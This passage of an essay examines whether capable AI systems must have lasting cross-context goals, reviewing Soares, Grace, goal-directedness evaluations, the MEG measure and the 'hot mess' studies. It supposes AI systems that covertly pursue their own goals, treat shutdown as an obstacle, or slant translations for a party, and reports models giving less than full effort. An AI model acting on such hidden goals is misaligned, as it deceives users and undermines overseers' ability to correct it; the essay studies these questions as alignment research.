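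If Mitchell's point is about how to use the word "intelligent", then by definition no truly intelligent machine will burn up all the energy. But this shouldn't reassure us, because a machine that did so would be just as destructive under another name. Someone who predicts that generally intelligent systems will be dangerous, but refuses to call a system generally intelligent unless it has lasting goals, protects that prediction from counterexamples. Mitchell's definition would protect a prediction of safety in the same way.

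Mitchell is better read as making a prediction about machines. Perhaps nothing could be clever enough to gather all that energy without also being clever enough to see that nobody wanted it to. Müller and Cannon mention a similar worry, that superhuman planning would seem to require understanding agents and their intentions. This is plausible, and it doesn't depend on a definition. But understanding what someone wants is different from doing it. One commenter on the debate compared the machine to a person who discovers that her desires differ from those her parents wanted her to have, and keeps her own. The politically ambitious translator is another example, since she has to know what a faithful version would be in order to soften it skilfully.

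*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* suggests that Russell used "intelligent" to mean the capacity to influence the future flexibly in the service of many goals, while Mitchell used it to mean something more like being friendly or helpful. They could have dropped the word and asked whether people might build a machine that has the capacity Russell described but isn't friendly or helpful.

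### Who has to show what?

A defender can still choose a definition that includes goals. She might say: "By 'general intelligence' I mean the ability to succeed at a wide range of tasks, together with goals that last from one context to the next. Other people can use the term as they like. I'm interested in machines of this kind because I think they would be dangerous." There is nothing wrong with this. Bostrom gives a similar reason for his own, thinner definition, which is that instrumental rationality is the most relevant concept for working out what different systems would do. Her argument would be:

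1. Any system that is generally intelligent in this sense would be dangerous.
2. People will build such systems.
3. So people will build dangerous systems.

The argument for AI risk neither equivocates nor begs the question as long as "generally intelligent" keeps its stipulated meaning. The definition makes it easier to show that such systems would be dangerous, but correspondingly harder to show that people will build them. Good test results support only half of what someone making the argument has to show under this definition.

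Suppose someone whose definition of general intelligence requires cross-context goals is 90% confident that somebody will build a machine that matches people at nearly every task, and thinks there is a 20% chance that such a machine would have those goals. She should then be 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, confident that the machine will fit her definition. If she instead quotes a 90% forecast for "general intelligence" from forecasters who had only test performance in mind, she overstates the probability fivefold. Readers would have to compare her definition with the forecast to notice the error.

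*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a related complaint about how people use the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's original arguments support a modest thesis about what is theoretically possible, but according to the essay, people then substitute a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The essay calls the modest thesis the "motte", meaning the position people retreat to when the stronger one is challenged.

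The complaint has less force against Bostrom and Armstrong. Armstrong was answering people who held that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute them. He says that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Similarly, one possible machine that is generally capable but has no lasting goals is enough to refute the claim that every generally capable machine must have them. But possible examples can't show which kind of machine people will build, and both sides need evidence for that.

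### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

Nate Soares's post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) comes closest to deriving goals from competence. Some people had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and asked when those who had predicted "agents" would change their minds. Soares replied that the AI systems of the time were also bad at long-horizon tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that this and their apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact.

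Soares says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He isn't claiming that it feels desire. We don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long projects are full of surprises, and a system that switched to something new at every setback would never finish one. Whatever succeeds at long projects must therefore keep returning to some target, a connection Soares calls "almost tautological".

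For a single project, the link between long-horizon ability and wanting is nearly true by definition. A machine that spends six months translating a 900-page history, and chases the publisher for a missing chapter, wants in Soares's sense to finish the translation. Saying so adds little to saying that it can overcome obstacles. In the comments on Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one reader observed that if the argument is trivial, it has only trivial consequences, and that a case for risk also needs substantive assumptions. Another thought Soares had failed to distinguish being able to pursue goals from having one.

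A third reader posed a dilemma about chess programs, which plan many moves ahead but do nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board. If such a program counts as wanting to win, then knowing that a system wants something in this sense doesn't help us predict what it will do in the world. If it doesn't count, then a system can make long-term plans without wanting anything. Soares partly answers this by treating wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program can deal with surprises on the board, while a system that ran a business would have to deal with disruptions more like the board being tipped over. That system's wanting would be more robust, but it would still be pursuing a single target.

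The most important objection here concerns systems that will pursue whatever goal people give them. Suppose a language model can identify the best action for achieving X or Y equally well, and someone connects it to equipment that carries out its answers. If a user asks for X, the system will find ways around the obstacles to X, so by Soares's definition it wants X. But the user can change what it wants by typing a different request. The commenter who raised this objection says that arguments for AI risk rely on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. Anyone who says that a system that completes a long task wanted to complete it, and then that a system that wants something will undermine safety measures, is using "want" in two senses.

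Defenders of the post had two replies. One was that the critic had changed the question from whether a system can do difficult things without wanting anything to whether it can do them without wanting some particular thing. They thought a system that answered hard and varied questions well enough would probably have goals, and that answering questions probably wouldn't be the main one. That may be true, but it's a prediction and doesn't follow from the definition of wanting. The other reply was that we should look at the whole system. A model that wants nothing can be part of a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next action, and the combination may pursue a target very persistently. This matters for safety, but the target could simply be the one that the program's user typed in.

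Soares's definition doesn't imply anything about what a system wants in other contexts. The wide array of starting points it mentions is a range of circumstances in which a system pursues the *same* outcome, not a range of tasks. A machine could overcome every obstacle to finishing the history, then every obstacle to putting a hospital's records in order, and keep nothing from the first project that affected the second. Although it would want something throughout each project, it would not want any one thing throughout both.

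To reach the claim, Soares also needs his separate thesis that the target a system pursues need not be the one people trained it on or asked for. His example is human evolution. Wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends led our ancestors to have many descendants, but people never wanted descendants above all else, as the invention of birth control shows. He expects trained machines to similarly pursue "a tangled web of correlates" of their training targets. These goals would be the machine's own, and it would presumably keep them from one job to the next. People who tried to shut it down would be another obstacle to achieving them.

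This is close to the claim, and it is a hypothesis about the effects of training, not a tautology. Soares says he offers "even less argument" for it than for the link between long tasks and wanting. At least one commenter held the opposite view, predicting that AI systems could manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, and still lack "general, cross-situational goal-directedness". Because the two make different predictions about AI systems, their disagreement isn't just about the word "want".

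A later reviewer of the post thought its main points were obvious, and added that a machine could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, with integrity taking priority when the two conflict. Acting with integrity would also be a cross-context goal. So even if Soares is right that capable machines will have lasting wants, it still matters a great deal what those wants are.

### Support that does not come from a definition

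Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructs the argument for existential risk with goals as a separate premise: if people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be "goal-directed". She lists three reasons to expect this:

- Economic value: goal-directed behaviour is useful, because people can give a system an objective and leave it to decide what needs doing.
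- Training: machine learning may produce goal-directed systems even when nobody intends it to.
- Coherence arguments: a system with inconsistent preferences may have reason to make them consistent, so a system that is somewhat goal-directed may become more so.

These are claims about markets, training methods and how systems change themselves, so they could support the claim without begging the question. Grace mainly worries that they may not all support the same kind of goal-directedness. The kind that would make most goals dangerous is utility maximisation, which means always doing whatever best serves one consistent set of preferences. A utility maximiser has a reason to control anything that might be useful to it. But a customer who wants a clean house doesn't need a utility maximiser. Grace imagines a robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in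 the hallway. Together, the reflexes would reliably keep the house tidy, but the robot wouldn't look for new ways to tidy it or for ways to become more single-minded.

Economic pressure might even favour robots that act on reflexes over robots that maximise utility. If utility maximisers tend to cause harm whenever their goals are slightly wrong, many buyers will prefer something more predictable, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who try to help the company in unexpected ways.

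Coherence arguments point towards utility maximisation, but Grace doubts that a system would always become a utility maximiser. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it tries to make these preferences consistent by valuing oranges the same as pears, they will still be circular.

She also points out that a maximiser needs long-term goals before it has much reason to take control of anything. For example, someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the game raising money to become a better player. People seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so the demand for machines that do may be small. Anyone who argues for the claim from economic value would have to show that customers will pay for machines with goals that outlast the job, or that machines bought to do the job will have such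 goals anyway.

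## How can the claim be tested without building it into the definition?

Grace doubts that customers will want machines whose goals outlast the job, while Soares expects training to produce such goals whatever customers want. To find out who is right, we need separate tests of how capable a system is and how far its goals persist across contexts. The claim then becomes a prediction that every system above a certain level on the first test will also score high on the second, and a single well-established exception would refute it.

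For the first test, evaluators can use a goal-neutral set of tasks, with no items that reward lasting aims. Including such items would make the two scores rise together by construction. Evaluators should also set the pass mark in advance. Otherwise, a defender of the claim who is faced with an exception can decide that the system wasn't generally capable after all, as Butch did with Barb's sense of humour.

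For the second test, evaluators could look for an outcome that the system favours across unrelated jobs without being asked. The jobs might be translating a contract, repairing a spreadsheet and planning a delivery route. Each would have two equally good ways to finish, one of which helps a political party. Helping the party should require different actions in different jobs, because otherwise a habit, such as always writing "vous", could be mistaken for a goal of the system's own. The evaluators should also check that nobody has given the system a standing instruction to help the party, since that would be a very broad assigned goal.

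### The four combinations

| | Goals end with the job | One goal carries over |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | Excellent work of every kind. What the system favours in one job doesn't help to predict the next. | Excellent work of every kind, with small choices in unrelated jobs that all serve one outcome. |
| Low capability | Many mistakes, with no pattern except habits. | Many mistakes, and repeated clumsy attempts to bring about one outcome. |

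The politically ambitious translator belongs at the top right, and an equally skilled colleague who cares only about her current commission belongs at the top left. A phrase-matching program belongs at the bottom left. A party enthusiast with poor French, who puts slogans into every document without deceiving anyone, belongs at the bottom right.

Only a capable system without lasting goals, in the top left, would refute the claim. The enthusiast is consistent with it, since the claim doesn't say that only capable systems have lasting goals. If most capable systems turned out to be at the top right and most weak ones at the bottom left, this would support the more modest view that capability and lasting goals tend to go together. But companies may train their newest models both to know more and to work longer without supervision, and then the two scores would rise together even if neither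 depended on the other. Training two versions of one model to the same level of skill, and encouraging initiative in only one, would be more informative.

The top left is also the hardest place to put a system with confidence. A translator who is waiting for access to sensitive papers does the same impeccable work until then as a colleague who has no such goal. Evaluators can report that no lasting goal appeared under the conditions they tried, which is stronger evidence the more varied those conditions were.

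### Ability and effort

A system may do badly at a task because it can't do better or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it like this:

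$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the result we would expect if the model fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

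The tasks take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of about 10%. To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$, the researchers ask the model only to work out the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 rounds in which a builder makes errors of this size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

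Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's average 16.8 cm and the model's own average 16.2 cm. The model beats random by 1.2 cm and the simulated builder beats it by 1.8 cm, so the model's score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that was worse at measuring could still score 1 if its towers were as good as its measuring allowed.

In another task, the model is given the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers as close to equal in height as possible, which tests how much effort it puts into reasoning. In a third, it must also build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks. For each task, the researchers separately test the component skills, such as listing possible arrangements or building a given one.

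Eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task and subtask 30 times in March and April 2025. No model clearly made full use of its abilities in the two tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results were too uncertain to rule out full effort. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them.

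Other results also showed a gap between ability and effort. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was their only task, but no better than other models when they also had to plan it. To test whether long conversations caused the shortfall, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when left to do the whole task, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it still didn't fully use its abilities.

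The models ranked in a similar order across all four tasks, and in most cases also when the researchers counted how often a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model that depends only partly on the task. This property is more like conscientiousness than a cross-context goal, and we can't tell from it whether a model has any goals once the work is done.

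Everitt and colleagues say they assess only the goal in the prompt, not any goals a model has from its training. This also makes low scores ambiguous. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring every block ten times. If the same aim also made the model skimp on checking contracts, a cross-context goal would be *lowering* its score. So we can't tell from a high or low score which column of the table a model belongs in.

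The method also works best for tasks that divide naturally into subtasks, and it assumes that short subtasks need less motivation than long tasks. All the tasks come from one toy world, while the researchers would ideally like hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. They also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies, so the results don't cover them.

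*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise tests an agent's capabilities first and then changes its surroundings. The agent coped well when the changes left the task equally difficult and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. These results are evidence about how firmly an agent holds an assigned goal while working on it. The study also uses probes, simple programs that try to read information about the goal from a model's internal activity before and after it reasons. Similar probes might one day help to find a goal that a system carries into tasks where nobody mentioned it.

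### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

To detect a goal that nobody assigned, we need some way to score how well it fits what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea, that we may ascribe a goal when this helps us predict behaviour, into a number. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision between $k$ options, it is

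$$\mathrm{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\beta(\text{action}) - \log \frac{1}{k}\right]$$

$P_\beta$ is the most random prediction of behaviour that is consistent with having the goal and pursuing it at competence level $\beta$. The formula takes the accuracy of this prediction at the $\beta$ that predicts best, then subtracts the accuracy of guessing that every option is equally likely.

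In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does is then

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

A coin-flip prediction gives $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and one that wandered at random would score 0.

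A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because competence can be negative in this formula. In the toy case about universal intelligence, the agent that skilfully avoided reward came last. MEG would rate that agent and the quick learner as equally goal-directed, since one avoided reward as reliably as the other obtained it. A test of the claim needs a measure of goals that, like MEG, doesn't simply repeat the measure of success.

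The score depends on which goal the evaluator considers. An evaluator can supply one goal, or have a program search a class of goals for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. The search can find the wrong goal. In a small grid-world experiment, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching any of several squares. The agent always went to the nearest ones, so the search identified reaching only those squares as its goal.

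The score depends just as much on which goals we consider. Suppose half the translator's clients ask for formal letters and half for informal ones, and she always does as they ask. If we consider only goals about how formal the letters are, she scores 0, because she writes each kind half the time. She scores the maximum of 0.69 if we also consider goals that relate the letter to the client's request. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues point out that to see what an agent that takes instructions is aiming at, we have to consider goals that involve the instruction.

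At the other extreme, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the top score if the goals being considered can be about its own actions. The paper therefore says that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

One could adapt this method to look for cross-context goals. Evaluators would watch a system in some jobs, guess its goal, and write down what that goal predicts in 20 unrelated jobs before seeing them. Suppose each new job has two equally good endings, and the evaluators give a probability of 0.8 to the one that helps the party. If they are right 16 times, the guessed goal has improved their predictions by about 0.28 bits per job compared with a coin flip, the same gain as the mouse's 0.19 in different units. A system with no such preference would match 16 or more of the predictions only about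 0.6% of the time. It would match 10 on average, and the evaluators would do worse than a coin flip by about 0.32 bits per job.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer state, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer state as towards the distant outcome. So we don't have to wait a year for evidence of a year-long plan. But they add that we then can't distinguish the nearer aim from one the agent has for its own sake. An examiner may find that the translator aims to do impeccable work tomorrow without learning whether she wants to please the client or to get at the sensitive papers.

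### Changing the situation

MEG describes behaviour under the observed conditions. If those conditions change, a goal that predicted behaviour well may no longer predict it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour well only because they happened to correlate with the true goals.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, proposes intervention-based tests meant to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store goal information and keep it stable. The paper applies its framework to a continuum from simple physical systems to living things and current AI. Its subject, systems that encode preferred states and pursue them across contexts, is much closer to the claim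 than effort at stacking blocks is.

One test is to change the translator's circumstances and see how she responds. Suppose she keeps softening phrases that would embarrass the party, which could be a habit or a political aim. If an editor starts restoring the original wording, a translator with the habit will go on softening phrases, while one with the aim will look for another way to protect the party, perhaps by sending the document late. If the party then changes its position on a tax, a translator with the aim will start protecting the new position, while one with the habit will keep protecting the old one. With a machine, researchers could also find where it seems to store information about the party, alter that information, and see whether its behaviour changes in both contracts and delivery routes.

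Such an experiment would still need to test the machine in unrelated contexts. If altering the stored information changed only how the machine translated one contract, the researchers would have found a goal specific to that contract.

### Do people think of intelligent things as single-minded?

If the ordinary concept of intelligence included pursuing a lasting goal, people should tend to rank things with steadier goals as more intelligent. In an informal survey, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) found the opposite. Four people listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked these by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. There were 14 participants, since one person both made a list and ranked by intelligence.

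The question about coherence covered how well a thing's behaviour could be explained as optimizing "a single fixed utility function", how well it fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the thing was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Among living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models alike, those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess theory" is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

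The people who ranked intelligence evidently didn't treat single-mindedness as a requirement for it. But they were told that the question was about capability, not how effectively a thing uses its intelligence, which steered them away from goals. The survey is therefore better evidence that people *can* separate intelligence from single-mindedness than that they usually do.

The survey is also very small. The participants all knew Sohl-Dickstein, and all had or were working towards a PhD. They broadly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have been answering different questions. Sohl-Dickstein calls the results suggestive and offers another explanation for them. Crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones, but seem less so because we understand fewer of the things they do.

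A person can have low coherence and still have lasting goals. Someone who wants to write novels, raise children and see her party win has three cross-context goals, even though pursuing one will often hinder the others. So the survey, like nostalgebraist's example of his own planning, is evidence against a single goal that controls everything, but hardly any evidence against the claim.

Sohl-Dickstein concluded that we should worry less about a superintelligent machine that relentlessly pursues the wrong goal. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* uncharitably took him to argue that stronger agents are no threat to weaker ones, because they can harm them only if they are more coherent, and they are in fact less coherent. That conclusion is false, since stronger species have driven many weaker ones extinct. But Sohl-Dickstein accepts that incoherent machines could cause accidents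 and says that growing ability might outweigh falling coherence. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objects more fairly that the survey is too weak to support his conclusions, and that it would be more useful to ask how much a system influences its surroundings.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein and others later looked for the same pattern in language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times and divided their errors into two parts:

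$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model's error can be split into bias, which recurs from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when a model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction. The idea is that a model pursuing the wrong goal will go wrong in the same way each time.

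The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. They covered multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems, and questions about the model's attitudes to safety. In most cases, the researchers collected at least 30 answers per question. They also trained small models of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that works step by step to find the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

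In every setting, errors were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so for the science and programming tasks the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the *same* question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models got larger. Averaging $E$ of o4-mini's answers to a science question reduced the variance to roughly $1/E$ of its original size but did not change the bias.

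Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that advanced systems are likely to fail inconsistently, in ways that don't correspond to the pursuit of a stable goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this conclusion conflates two meanings of "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't stick to a plan. In the "Hot Mess" paper's sense, a model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand is extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever goes wrong, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent.

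The paper's formula for the programming problems supports this. Suppose a model's code passes a test in 15 of 30 attempts. The error is 0.5, half from bias squared and half from variance, so error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 0.5. If a better model passes the same test in 27 attempts, the error falls to 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, and error-incoherence rises to 0.9. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. This doesn't explain the difference between long and short attempts, since their scores were similar, but it makes a rise in error-incoherence poor evidence that a model is becoming less goal-directed.

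The critic also says that the paper emphasises the results that fit its theory, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most experiments. A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted some of the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In their online summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent" and say the effect of long tasks is their most robust finding. They add that their method needs well-defined correct answers, which limits what it can show about hidden objectives.

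The experiments are limited as a test of the claim because they compare attempts at one question, not what a model does in unrelated jobs. Consistent errors also don't have to come from a goal. A translator who always renders "eventually" as "éventuellement", which means "possibly", makes the same mistake every time, but not in pursuit of a goal.

One set of questions bears more directly on the claim because it asks models about matters such as their own survival. In almost every sample, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected. If it firmly wanted to stay connected and reported this honestly, its answers should have been steadier. But the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable, and a model's answers about being disconnected may not match what it would do.

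Inconsistent errors don't rule out a lasting goal either. Suppose a translation system works through a large archive 30 times. It mistranslates 1,000 ordinary passages at random, each in 5% of attempts, and ten politically sensitive passages every time, always in favour of the same party. The total error is 60, of which 47.5 is variance, so error-incoherence is about 0.79. By this measure the system's errors are mostly incoherent, but a client who found those ten passages would be right to suspect that the system had a lasting goal.
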